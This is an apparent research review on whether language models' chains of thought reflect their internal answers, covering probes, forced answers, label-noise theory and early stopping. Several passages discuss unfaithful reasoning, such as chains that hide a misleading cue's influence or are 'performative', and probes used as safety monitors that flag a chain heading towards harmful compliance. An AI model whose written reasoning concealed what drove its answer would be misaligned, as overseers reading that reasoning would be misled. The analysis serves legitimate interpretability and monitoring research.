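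When a model's chain of thought ends in a wrong answer, the model may never have settled on the right one. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) tracks the scores of the options in multiple-choice questions about images, using only chains that ended wrong. Before any reasoning, the correct option averaged 0.285 and the eventual wrong answer averaged 0.268. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, the wrong answer was ahead, and it stayed ahead. The correct option's small initial lead suggests that the models were mostly guessing at first.

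### How confidence in the final answer builds

Forced answers alone don't show gradual changes in confidence. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tracked the probability of the model's final answer after each step. It tested eight models on common-sense, legal, science and multi-step reasoning questions, mostly from datasets where earlier work had found that chains help little.

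Distilled models, which learn by imitating the chains of a stronger reasoning model, gave a different answer after the chain than before it in 65 percent of cases. Ordinary instruction-tuned models did so in 25 percent of cases, and reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning did so in 24 percent. These figures compare only the answers before and after the chain, so a case where the model changed its answer and then changed it back counts as unchanged.

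The distilled models usually became confident late, often at the last step. They started with their probability spread more evenly over the options, which suggests that many of their changes began from a guess. The instruction-tuned models' probabilities mostly stayed flat, except on the graduate-level science questions. One reasoning model, QwQ-32B, had probabilities that shifted clearly even where its answer stayed the same.

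Flat confidence along a chain doesn't prove that the chain is unfaithful. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added misleading cues to the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option, and examined the cases in which the cue changed the answer. QwQ-32B's confidence in the suggested option was high and flat even when its chain acknowledged the cue's influence. In a distilled 7-billion-parameter model, confidence rose along the chain, so the text seemed to be guiding the answer, but some of these chains never acknowledged the cue.

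### Do right and wrong chains take different paths?

Yu and colleagues used the same kind of path to predict whether the final answer is correct. Let $q_i^*$ be the probability of the model's final answer after step $i$ of a chain with $T$ steps. Their method, STEP, takes a weighted average:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{T} w_i\, q_i^*}{\sum_{i=1}^{T} w_i}, \qquad w_i = e^{\beta i/T}$$

With $\beta = 0$, every step counts equally, and a larger $\beta$ gives later steps more weight. The simpler yes/no version only counts the steps at which the final answer was the most probable, so it treats a leading probability of 0.30 the same as one of 0.99.

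The metric for these scores was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct chain scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where chance is 50 percent. For Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, STEP reached 75.9 percent, compared with 70.7 for the best yes/no version and 54.0 for entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was about the tokens it wrote. For Llama-3-8B on the same benchmark, STEP reached 82.3 percent, compared with 77.5 for the best yes/no version and 49.8 for entropy.

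On average, the correct chains gave the final answer a higher probability at every stage and ended near certainty, while the incorrect chains levelled off lower. A wrong final answer is therefore less likely than a correct one to have been the model's answer earlier in the chain, so final-answer labels for training probes are probably least accurate on the questions the model gets wrong.

The difference might come from the questions, though, because a hard question can cause both low confidence and a wrong answer. These averages don't compare right and wrong chains for the same question. The comparison with entropy also favors STEP, because entropy is averaged over every word of the chain while STEP targets the answer directly.

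It's also unclear how much the path contributes. For Llama-3-8B, performance levelled off at a $\beta$ of about 5 to 10. With eight steps and $\beta = 10$, the last step alone gets about 71 percent of the weight. Putting more weight on the early steps made the predictions worse. Much of the signal may therefore come from the model's confidence at the end, with the earlier steps adding a little.

### Confidence that comes too early

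*Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) treats early confidence as a warning, whereas Yu and colleagues' results make it look like a good sign. Gai, Zeng and colleagues sampled several forced answers at each of eleven points along a chain and recorded the share that agreed with the final answer. They call a chain prematurely confident if the rank correlation between this share and the position in the chain is below 0.4, which they take to mean that the share doesn't rise steadily.

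They tested two 32-billion-parameter models, one instruction-tuned and one distilled, and had another language model, o3-mini, count the logical flaws in each chain. On CommonsenseQA, the prematurely confident chains averaged 0.47 flaws and the others 0.17. The relative differences were smaller on the other three datasets: 5.84 versus 4.36 on law-school admission questions, 2.78 versus 2.50 on graduate-level science, and 1.14 versus 1.05 on multi-step reasoning stories.

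Both findings can be true because a flawed chain may still end in the right answer. On the reasoning stories, 67.2 percent of the correct answers had at least one flaw in their reasoning. When a question is easy enough to answer immediately, errors in the written reasoning may not affect the answer.

The rank correlation is a rough measure of early confidence. A chain whose confidence rises steadily from 0.95 to 1.00 would count as gradual, and one whose confidence is low and erratic would count as premature. Gai and colleagues got similar groups with a second measure that gives early confidence more weight, so such misclassifications probably don't explain the whole result.

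The flaw counts may be too high. The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the chain, the fifth of the cases above. In Gai and colleagues' example, the model has to pick the idea that a man named James might *not* like. It writes in its chain that he would probably favour option D, then answers A. Gai and colleagues call this a contradiction, but the remark is a good reason to reject D. The language model that checked the chains may have made the same mistake elsewhere.

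*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test by creating shortcuts on purpose. It put the correct answer in the prompt and identified chains that ended correctly only when the answer was there. Confidence was high early in these chains, but usually built up gradually in the others. A score based on this difference separated the two groups with an AUROC of 78.4 percent for Qwen2.5-3B on maths problems with an explicit hint, but only 63.7 percent on code problems. A model may therefore be confident early because the question is easy or because it has found a shortcut, and the way its confidence changes often isn't enough to tell which.

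### Does the chain matter more on hard questions?

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested whether errors in a chain carry through to the answer. They took chains that had ended in a correct answer, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of cases on GSM8K (grade-school maths), 22.3 percent on MMLU and 40.9 percent on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). The model's normal accuracy on these benchmarks was 86.5, 74.8 and 57.9 percent, respectively.

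On GSM8K, the model nearly always reached the right answer even though the text now contained a mistake, and in most of these cases it didn't mention the mistake. Barez and colleagues describe this as silent correction. It means that a wrong number in the text needn't indicate a wrong intermediate answer.

The type of error differed between datasets, so Jia and Mu also ran matched tests. Changing a number led to a wrong answer in 64.5 percent of cases on BIG-Bench Hard's multi-step arithmetic, about 16 times the rate on GSM8K. They attribute nearly all the variation to task difficulty. But misleading statements inserted into the same arithmetic tasks led to a wrong answer in at most 24.2 percent of cases, so the type of error seems to matter more than they suggest.

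The pattern fits the 2023 results, in which the chain changed the answer most on tasks where the model did badly without one. Gai and colleagues found that premature confidence grows with difficulty, which seems to conflict with this pattern, but they observed it in models that they had trained with reinforcement learning on number puzzles. On the hardest puzzles, the models rarely produced gradual reasoning, so training had little of it to reward. Jia and Mu, by contrast, kept only chains that had at least three steps and ended correctly, which would exclude most hasty guesses on hard questions. The experiments also measure different things, since a model can settle early on a weakly supported answer and still change it when someone inserts a confident false statement.

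Models respond differently to reasoning errors on the same task, so difficulty isn't the only influence. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2026) corrupted steps in 100 chains from PrOntoQA, a test of logical deduction, and measured each model's confidence in the correct answer. Llama-3.1-8B lost about 84 percent of its confidence margin on average. Gemma-2-9B, which answered 99 percent of the questions correctly, became more confident when its chain contained an error.

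## What does a probe learn when the final answer labels every token?

In the ticket chain, a final-answer probe gets the label C at every token, including those in "so B looks right". Training on many chains labelled this way teaches the probe to predict a chain's final answer, which sometimes differs from the model's leading answer at that point.

### Why training produces a forecast

Suppose that many chains pass through nearly the same hidden state $h_i$, and that a quarter of them end with A and the rest with B. The probe receives the same input each time, so it has to give the same output. If it puts probability $p_a$ on answer $a$, its average cross-entropy loss over these chains is

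$$-\sum_a P(a_T = a \mid h_i)\,\log p_a$$

This loss is smallest when $p_a = P(a_T = a \mid h_i)$ for every answer. Here the best output is 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B, with an average loss of 0.56. Suppose the model favoured A at this point in all the chains. A probe that detected this and gave A a probability of 0.9 would have an average loss of 1.75, so training would push it away from the accurate reading.

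A real probe only approximates this target, because its data are limited and a linear probe can't represent every function of $h_i$. An attention probe has the same kind of target, but it forecasts from all the hidden states up to position $i$.

The forecast is related to the current answer by the law of total probability:

$$P(a_T = a \mid h_i) = \sum_b P(a_T = a \mid a_i = b, h_i)\; P(a_i = b \mid h_i)$$

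The sum runs over every answer $b$ that the model could favour at position $i$. A faithful signal would output the last factor, $P(a_i = b \mid h_i)$. The factor before it is the probability that a model favouring $b$ in this state will give $a$ as its final answer. The loss depends only on the whole sum, so training doesn't separate the two factors.

### A thousand chains

The gap between the two can be large. In an invented example, 1,000 chains are all cut at the same step, on questions with two possible answers. The model favours A in 600 chains and B in 400. Of the chains favouring A, 400 are on easy questions and 200 are on hard ones, where the model usually abandons A.

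| Chains at this step | Number | Switch later | End with A | End with B | Best forecast for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour A, easy | 400 | 30 | 370 | 30 | 0.925 |
| Favour A, hard | 200 | 150 | 50 | 150 | 0.25 |
| Favour B | 400 | 40 | 40 | 360 | 0.10 |

A probe that reads the current answer perfectly outputs A for the first 600 chains and B for the other 400. It matches the final answer in 370 + 50 + 360 = 780 chains, so it scores 78 percent against final-answer labels.

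Another probe also detects difficulty. It outputs B for the hard chains because three-quarters of them will end with B. It matches the final answer in 370 + 150 + 360 = 880 chains, or 88 percent, but matches the model's current answer in only 800, or 80 percent. A researcher who chooses between the two probes by test accuracy will pick this one, which scores ten points higher, even though it is less faithful to the model's current answer.

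The same thing can happen when a researcher chooses a layer. Boppana and colleagues train one probe per layer and report the one that best predicts the final answer. This is a sensible way to find the best forecast, but a layer with more information about difficulty could beat a layer that represents the current answer more clearly.

Checking the probe's calibration wouldn't reveal the problem either. The probe that detects difficulty can be perfectly calibrated. Exactly a quarter of the chains to which it gives A a probability of 0.25 end with A, even though the model favours A in all of them.

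### When the current answer can be recovered

Statisticians have studied a similar problem, called label noise, in which a classifier learns from labels that are sometimes wrong. Here the current answer is the clean label and the final answer is the noisy one. The mathematics is the same, although the final answer isn't noise in the ordinary sense, since it is the model's actual output.

The easiest case is when the chance of switching depends only on the current answer and the position. The switching probabilities then form one fixed matrix $M$ for each position, with entries $M_{ab} = P(a_T = a \mid a_i = b)$. If $f$ is the vector of forecasts and $p$ the vector of probabilities for the current answer, then

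$$f = Mp, \qquad p = M^{-1}f$$

*Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) gives this inversion as the standard way to recover clean probabilities. Overall, 70 percent of the example's A chains end with A, and so do 10 percent of its B chains. If difficulty made no difference, the forecast for A would be $0.7p + 0.1(1-p)$, where $p$ is now the probability that the model currently favours A. Solving for $p$ gives

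$$p = \frac{f - 0.1}{0.6}$$

A forecast of 0.7 then becomes a current probability of 1, and a forecast of 0.1 becomes 0. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) derives the general version of this formula for two classes.

The denominator is the difference between the two rates, 0.7 and 0.1. If half of the A chains and half of the B chains ended with A, the denominator would be zero, and the final answer would contain no information about the current answer. Dividing by a small denominator magnifies errors in the forecast. With a denominator of 0.1, a forecast that is off by 0.02 gives a current probability that is off by 0.2. This is most likely to be a problem early in a chain, when the model has the most time left to change its answer.

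Early positions cause another difficulty if the model may have no answer yet. With four letters and "no answer yet", there are five possible current states but only four final answers. The matrix then has four rows and five columns, so it has no inverse, and different mixtures of current states can produce the same forecast.

The researcher also has to know $M$. According to *Dual T* (2020), identifying $M$ from noisy labels requires some knowledge of the clean labels. That knowledge often comes from anchor points, which are inputs whose true class is practically certain. The last tokens of a chain would be good anchor points because the model is writing its answer there, but they can't be used to estimate $M$ for the middle of the chain, where the chance that the model later switches answers is different.

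### When final labels aren't enough

A fixed matrix describes real chains poorly. Experiments by Datta and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues show that the chance of a switch depends on the task and the question. Hidden states contain information about both the task and the question.

In the example, applying the correction for a fixed matrix to the probe that detects difficulty gives wrong results. The forecast for the easy A chains goes from 0.925 to 1.375, and the forecast for the hard chains stays at 0.25, although the model favours A in all of them. A reader can tell from the 1.375 that the matrix is wrong, because a probability can't exceed 1, but can't tell from the 0.25, which is a valid probability.

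More data wouldn't help, because the final labels fit more than one explanation. Among the 200 hard chains, 50 end with A and 150 with B. The model might favour A in all of them now and switch in 150 later, or it might already favour B in 150 and never switch. Both explanations produce the same training labels, so no method that uses only those labels and the hidden states can determine which is true.

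*Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, 2022) gives a similar example for a single input. With one noisy label per input, the switching probabilities generally cannot be identified. The paper proves that three labels per input are enough to identify them if each label is informative and their errors are independent given the true label.

Continuation sampling, in which a researcher finishes the same chain several times, only gives more samples of the final answer from the same state. If 15 of 20 completions from a hard chain end with B, the researcher can forecast the final answer more precisely, but still can't tell whether the model favours A or B now. Labels for the current answer have to come from some other measurement.

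Whether the probe's top choice is still right depends on how often the model switches answers. For two classes, Menon and colleagues show that the best classifier stays the same if the chance of a label flip depends only on the input and is always below one half. The model switches in 7.5 percent of the easy chains and 10 percent of the B chains, so the current answer is still the probe's top choice in both groups. It switches in 75 percent of the hard chains, so the top choice is wrong there.

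Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, extend the analysis to any number of classes. They measure how much the noisy labels reveal about the clean ones at each input, using

$$\min_j \frac{\max_k f_k - f_j}{\max_k p_k - p_j}$$

where $f$ and $p$ are the noisy and clean probabilities. The value is 0.85 for the easy A chains and 0.8 for the B chains. For the hard chains it is 0, as it is wherever the noisy and clean top answers differ.

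Zhu and colleagues prove that these inputs limit accuracy. If they make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the data and there are $K$ classes, any method trained only on noisy labels has, in the worst case, an excess error of at least about $\varepsilon(K-1)/K$, which is 10 percent in the example. A researcher who knew which chains were hard, but not their current answers, could reach this bound by guessing on those chains. The probe trained on final answers is wrong on all of them, so its excess error is 20 percent.

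Zhu and colleagues conclude that ignoring the noise is nearly optimal in the worst case, because its error is at most about $\varepsilon$ once there is enough data. They also obtained state-of-the-art results on CIFAR-N, a set of images with noisy labels, by training a linear classifier on fixed features, which is very close to how a linear probe works. These results support the usual practice of training on final answers when nothing else is available and switches are mostly rare. They don't guarantee that the probe will be right at states where the model usually goes on to change its answer, and those states are the reason to measure the current answer.

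More elaborate methods add assumptions. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) lists several from earlier work, including a limit on the noise rate and extra information about the matrix. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) still uses a fixed matrix and cites earlier work where this was effective even though the noise may have varied between inputs. It also assumes that each noisy label is more likely under its own true class than under any other. In the example, this holds even for the hard chains, since 25 percent of them end with A, compared with 10 percent of the B chains. So the probe's top choice for the hard chains can be wrong even when the assumption holds.

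### When a forecast is the right thing to learn

None of this matters if the researcher wants to predict how the chain will end. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) describes probes that forecast a reasoning model's final output, such as whether it will be harmful, and labels the hidden states with what the model actually did. If a chain seems to be heading for a refusal but the model will end up complying, a safety monitor should flag it before the change. For this purpose the final label is correct at every token, and the probe that scores 88 percent in the example is better. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) also trains probes to predict the final answer along whole chains, which suits a question about planning.

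Final answers are also easier to collect, because they require no generation beyond the chain and no interruption that might change the model's behaviour. Forecasting the final answer also makes sense at positions where the model has no answer yet.

Such a probe is also useful for stopping a model early. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1's reasoning once their probe's confidence in an answer reached 95 percent, and took the probe's answer as the result. On MMLU this kept 97 percent of the original accuracy and used 68 percent fewer tokens. If the aim is to get the same answer with less text, it doesn't matter whether the model had already chosen that answer when it was stopped.

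However, a stopping rule could use more than a forecast of the final answer. If the model has the right answer now but is going to abandon it, the best decision is to stop and take the current answer, and the forecast may not reveal this. This is one reason Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues (2026), in *Same Beliefs, Different Policies*, train a probe on several outcomes at once.

### Do the usual repairs work?

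Someone who wants a probe to read the model's current answer might keep the final-answer labels but train only on tokens where those labels are likely to be right. These tokens can be chosen in several ways, and each changes which hidden states the probe learns from.

A probe can be trained only on tokens near the end of a chain, where the model has usually stopped changing its answer and the labels are mostly accurate. But by then the text often contains the answer, so the probe could learn to detect what the model has just written. *Why2Speak* (2026), which probes models that can decline to act, warns that hidden states at the end of a chain may contain information copied from the written explanation. If a probe trained on late tokens assigns equal probability to every option at an early token, the model may have no answer yet, or it may represent the answer in a way that the probe never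 saw in training.

**Giving later steps more weight** may not change what a probe learns at early steps. Multiplying the loss at a given hidden state by 0.1 or by 10 doesn't move its minimum, which is still the forecast $P(a_T \mid h_i)$. So if hidden states encode their position in the chain, a sufficiently flexible probe will learn the same forecast at early steps whatever the weights. The weights matter when the probe is too simple to fit every position well. It then fits the late steps better and applies what it learned there to the early ones, with the same risk of relying on copied text.

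Dropping the chains that changed answer works in the example. Removing these 220 chains leaves 780 whose labels all match the current answer, including 50 hard chains labelled A. A probe with enough data would learn to output A for hard chains.

It works because the hidden state there fully determines the current answer. Suppose that in a less clear-cut state, 60 of 100 chains favour A and 40 favour B, and that 25 percent of the A chains and 90 percent of the B chains keep their answer. Removing the chains that change their answer leaves 15 labelled A and 36 labelled B, so the probe learns to give B a probability of 0.71 even though most chains favoured A. The bias is always towards answers that the model tends to keep.

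The cut also removes the most informative chains. Hard chains fall from 20 percent of the example's data to about 6 percent. On Datta and colleagues' numeric problems, the cut would discard about four-fifths of Qwen3-4B's chains and probably keep the easiest questions. Keeping only the tokens after the last change of answer wastes less data, but it overrepresents late tokens again. Both methods require intermediate answers to find the changes, so the researcher could consider using those answers as labels directly.

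**Keeping only correct chains** removes those in which the model abandoned a right answer, but it keeps those in which the model corrected a wrong one, along with their wrong early labels. Suppose that the example's 180 switches from A to B are corrections, its 40 switches from B to A are mistakes, and 624 of the 780 unchanged chains are right. Then 804 chains remain, and 180 of them, or 22.4 percent, have the wrong label at this step, compared with 22.0 percent before filtering.

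In real data, removing incorrect chains could remove a larger share of the wrong labels, because Yu and colleagues' results suggest that early labels are wrong more often in those chains. But the probe would then have no examples of the model going wrong, which is often when a monitor is needed.

Keeping only correct chains can also create the appearance of steady progress. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) shows that in chains that end correctly, the model's chance of reaching the correct answer rises on average along the way. Suppose that this chance is 50 percent at one step and moves to either 80 or 20 percent at the next, with equal probability. Over all chains, the average stays at 50 percent. But the chains that reach 80 percent are four times as likely to end correctly, so selecting only correct chains is enough to raise the average to 68 percent (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20).

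### Labelling with the correct answer by mistake

Because a dataset comes with an answer key, it is easy to mistakenly train a probe on the correct answer $a^*$ instead of the model's final answer $a_T$. The probe then learns $P(a^* \mid h_i)$. In the ticket chain, every token would get the label D, an answer the model never favours. If a model gets 70 percent of its questions right, the two sets of labels differ for 30 percent of the chains, and a probe that perfectly predicted the model's final answer would score only 70 percent against the key.

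The difference shows up when the model is wrong. Han and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen3-8B's own answers to MMLU questions. On the 102 test questions that the model got wrong, the probe's output matched the model's answer 79.8 percent of the time and the correct answer 11.5 percent of the time. Someone who scored the probe against the answer key on these questions would have thought it had failed, even though it was predicting the model's answers, as it was trained to do. On questions that the model gets right, using the wrong label makes no difference to the score, because the two labels are the same.

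### Counting tokens as independent samples

With 500 chains of 2,000 tokens each, a researcher has a million labelled hidden states but only 500 final answers. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) also notes that hidden states from the same chain are strongly correlated.

Splitting the training and test data by question doesn't fix the error bars. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent samples that $n$ chains of $m$ tokens are worth:

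$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the probe's successes at two tokens of the same chain. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the million tokens give about as precise an estimate as 1,000 independent ones. For a probe with 80 percent accuracy, the 95 percent margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points. Treating the tokens as independent gives 0.08 points, which would make almost any difference between two probes look significant. Han and colleagues avoid this in their MMLU experiment by averaging accuracy within each question and then resampling whole questions to get their intervals.

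If every token counts equally in the loss, a chain of 10,000 tokens has twenty times the influence of one with 500. If the model changes its answer at token 8,000 of the longer chain, up to 8,000 hidden states get the same wrong label. The guarantees for learning from noisy labels assume independent samples, so that errors average out as the data grow. Because all tokens in a chain share the final-answer label, the probe's effective sample size is much closer to the number of chains than to the number of tokens.

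## How early can a probe read the final answer?

A final-answer probe predicts the answer a chain will end with, and studies differ on how early that prediction becomes accurate. Boppana and colleagues could often read DeepSeek-R1's final answer as soon as it started to reason about a factual question. In experiments on arithmetic and counting problems, researchers could not read the final answer until the model had almost finished.

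### Three predictions from the same chains

Boppana and colleagues collected chains from DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. They used questions from GPQA-Diamond and a subset of 5,280 questions from MMLU-Redux, a version of MMLU with its errors marked. At each point in a chain, they compared three predictions of the model's final answer: the attention probe's prediction, the forced answer, and a text reader's prediction. The text reader was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a second language model that saw the question and the chain so far and was told not to solve the question itself.

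On MMLU-Redux, the probes and forced answers initially matched the final answer far more often than the text reader did, but the text reader caught up later in the chain. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started much lower and improved together. This is a difference of degree, since even at the start of R1's GPQA chains, at least one of the probe and the forced answer was right about 60 percent of the time.

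Boppana and colleagues trained their probes only on MMLU questions, which could explain part of the difference. The R1 probe, averaged over whole chains, matched 67.77 percent of final answers on GPQA, about 20 percentage points fewer than on MMLU. Further training on 19 GPQA questions made almost no difference, but that may have been too few. The forced answers are better evidence that the benchmarks themselves differ, because they followed the same pattern and need no probe training.

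### The performativity rate

To put a number on performative reasoning, Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe and the text reader improve. They divided each chain into twentieths, smoothed the accuracy curves with a quadratic fit and averaged the difference between their slopes:

$$\text{performativity rate} = \left|\Delta_{\text{probe}} - \Delta_{\text{text}}\right|$$

Here $\Delta$ is the average slope of a method's accuracy along the chain. Suppose position runs from 0 to 1, the probe's accuracy rises from 85 to 95 percent, and the text reader's rises from 35 to 90 percent. The slopes are 0.10 and 0.55, so the rate is 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45. The same calculation works with forced answers in place of the probe.

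| Model and benchmark | Probe against text reader | Forced answer against text reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues take a rate near zero as a sign of genuine reasoning, because each new passage then helps the probe and the text reader about equally. R1 fits this account well. For gpt-oss-120b, the rate on GPQA is more than half its rate on MMLU, so the contrast between easy and hard questions is much weaker than for R1.

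The rate measures how quickly the gap closes, not how large it is. If the probe stayed 30 points ahead of the text reader throughout, the rate would be zero, even though the text lagged behind the model. The rate therefore needs to be read alongside the accuracy curves, which show a small gap for R1 on GPQA. The gap also depends on how readily the text reader guesses. The probe has to pick a letter at every position, while the text reader is instructed not to guess early.

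### Larger models show their answers earlier

Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU experiment on four smaller models trained to imitate R1's chains. The best probe's accuracy, averaged over the chain, rose with model size.

| Parameters | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 55.38 |
| 7 billion | 64.46 |
| 14 billion | 71.81 |
| 32 billion | 73.41 |
| 671 billion (R1 itself) | 87.98 |

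For the smallest model, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain. The gap between the probe and the text reader was also narrower in the smaller models, especially early on. Boppana and colleagues attribute this to large models having already memorised many of the facts, which lets them recall answers that a small model has to work out.

This is plausible, but the rows differ in more than size. R1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning, while the smaller models learned by imitation. Most of the probes for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models also failed to find the answer at any point, perhaps because their training was unstable, so the best result may understate how much information about the answer was available.

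### Does backtracking reflect real doubt?

If a model writes "Wait" while a probe gives its final answer a very high probability, the "Wait" may not reflect real uncertainty. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini label every step in which the model backtracked, expressed a sudden realisation or reconsidered something. They then picked out the chains in which the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90 percent throughout. For R1 on MMLU, 215 of 522 chains met this threshold.

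These confident chains had 0.020 such turning points per step, and the others had 0.045. For gpt-oss-120b, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. The paper's abstract says turning points occur "almost exclusively" in chains with large shifts in the probe's output. That is too strong, because the confident chains still had them about half as often as the rest. The confident chains also probably come from easy questions, where the model has less to reconsider, so the comparison doesn't show that any particular "Wait" marks a change of mind.

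Boppana and colleagues got mixed results when they looked for turning points within ten steps of a 20 percent shift in the probe's leading probability. On MMLU, reconsiderations in R1's reasoning were about twice as common after a shift as otherwise. On GPQA they were not, and the results changed substantially with the window size and the shift threshold.

### When the probe and the forced answer disagree

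An appendix to the paper compares the probe and the forced answer at the same step, counting whichever matches the final answer as right. When they disagreed early in R1's MMLU chains, the forced answer was right more often, but its advantage shrank as the chain went on. The forced answer was also right slightly more often at the start of R1's GPQA chains. For gpt-oss-120b, the probe did better on MMLU and the forced answer did better on GPQA, where training on a different benchmark may have hurt the probe.

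The forced answer has an advantage over the probe because the model can use all its layers and a few extra tokens to work out a reply, while the probe reads one layer. But in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the chain, while the probe became more accurate. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the forced answers depended too heavily on whatever calculation was under way.

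If the researcher interrupts the model while it is working through a wrong option, the forced answer may report that option. This would be an error in a forecast of the final answer, but it is what a reading of the intermediate answer should do. Scoring against the final answer counts it as a mistake, so the score can't show whether the probe or the forced answer better describes the model at that moment.

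### What stopping early saves

Stopping a chain once the probe is 95 percent confident works because the probe's confidence roughly matches how often it is right. The summary by Boppana and colleagues also gives results for GPQA-Diamond and gpt-oss-120b.

| Model and benchmark | Tokens saved | Accuracy, as a share of the full chain's |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 33.4% | 100.8% |
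| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 26.1% | 98.2% |

The paper's abstract gives higher token savings of up to 80 percent on MMLU, and the savings depend on the threshold. On GPQA, lowering R1's threshold to 80 percent saved half of the tokens and kept 97 percent of the accuracy. The apparent improvement to 100.8 percent of the original accuracy is a difference of about one question, since the GPQA test set has only 157 questions.

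These savings confirm that the final answer is often available early, because the score here is accuracy against the answer key. They don't show how much the probe itself contributes on MMLU. R1's forced answers there were already quite accurate at the start, so a useful comparison would be asking R1 to answer without reasoning, which would also save many tokens.

### Experiments that find the answer late

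An independent researcher got a very different result with Gemma-3-27B. The experiment used 500 MMLU-Pro questions, each reduced to the correct answer and one wrong one. The chains averaged 260 tokens, and the researcher used a linear probe to predict the correct answer from single tokens in the last 100 positions. The probe's accuracy stayed near chance until the last 40 tokens, then rose slowly, and reached the model's own accuracy only in the last ten.

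The probe could read the answer earlier with a second prompt, which instructed Gemma to choose an answer before working out its confidence. The model and questions were the same, so this timing depends partly on when the prompt requires an answer.

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) gave models arithmetic problems such as "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?". Three worked examples in the prompt showed the model how to write out each step. All problems of one type had the same format, so Kudo and colleagues could train a separate linear probe for every token position, layer and variable, each on 10,000 problems. The probes were trained to predict the correct values, which nearly always matched the models' own values because the models solved almost every problem.

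For Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe read the value of A with 17.9 percent accuracy before the chain began and 100 percent accuracy during it. Accuracy first passed 90 percent in the last equation, "A=6". The intermediate value B became readable in the equation "B=5". So the model seems to compute each value at about the time it writes it down.

Kudo and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these hidden states. They copied hidden states from a run on a different problem into the current run and counted how often the model then gave the other problem's answer. It often did when the states came from the chain, but rarely when they came from the problem statement. The answer therefore depended on the chain, at least when the model had learned from the prompt to write out every step.

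### A single reader for twelve tasks

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* finds early and late answers with one kind of probe. Its reader, Tele-Lens, takes the hidden state $h$ of a single token and computes

$$\tilde{h} = \mathrm{GeLU}(hA)\,B, \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(\tilde{h}L)$$

For Qwen3-32B, the matrix $A$ reduces the hidden state from 5,120 numbers to 256, and $B$ expands it again. GeLU is nonlinear, so this probe can represent more than a linear probe can. $L$ is the model's output matrix, which turns a hidden state into scores for possible tokens and stays fixed while the probe trains. The label is the model's final answer.

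In Parity, one of the 12 tasks, the model must determine whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The table gives the probability the probe assigned to the final answer after each of the last digits, where guessing would give 0.50. The 7-billion-parameter model had extra training on these tasks.

| Model | Third-last digit | Second-last digit | Last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
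| Qwen3-32B | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| 7-billion-parameter model | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.97 |

Another task, Cycle, asks whether a path connects two points. The probe could read the answer only once the model had traced a complete path or loop. The paper concludes that precise answers appear just one or two steps before the reasoning is complete.

But parity is an extreme case. In the paper's example, the digit to be counted makes up 18 of 41 digits. If that is typical, the last digit changes the count almost half the time, so even a probe that read the count so far perfectly would barely predict the final answer. The result shows that the model hasn't worked out the answer in advance, but its hidden states may still contain an up-to-date count.

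On MMLU and CommonsenseQA, the same kind of probe found a rough signal near the start of Qwen3-32B's chains. It predicted the correct answer less accurately than the model did without a chain, but it still helped identify easy questions. When the probe was confident within the first five tokens, the researchers had the model skip its reasoning. The model skipped it on 16.2 percent of CommonsenseQA questions, 12.4 percent of MMLU questions and no Parity questions. Skipping lowered average accuracy over the 12 tasks by only 0.03 percentage points.

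### Why do the results disagree?

The experiments differ in several ways at once.

| Experiment | Task | What the probe reads | Label | When it can read the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boppana and colleagues | MMLU-Redux | all tokens so far | final answer | often from the start |
| Boppana and colleagues | GPQA-Diamond | all tokens so far | final answer | gradually |
| Gemma-3-27B experiment | MMLU-Pro, two options | one token | correct answer | in the last 40 tokens |
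| Kudo and colleagues | arithmetic | one token at a fixed position | correct answer | as the model computes it |
| *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* | MMLU, CommonsenseQA | one token | final answer | roughly, near the start |
| *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* | Parity, Cycle | one token | final answer | in the last step or two |

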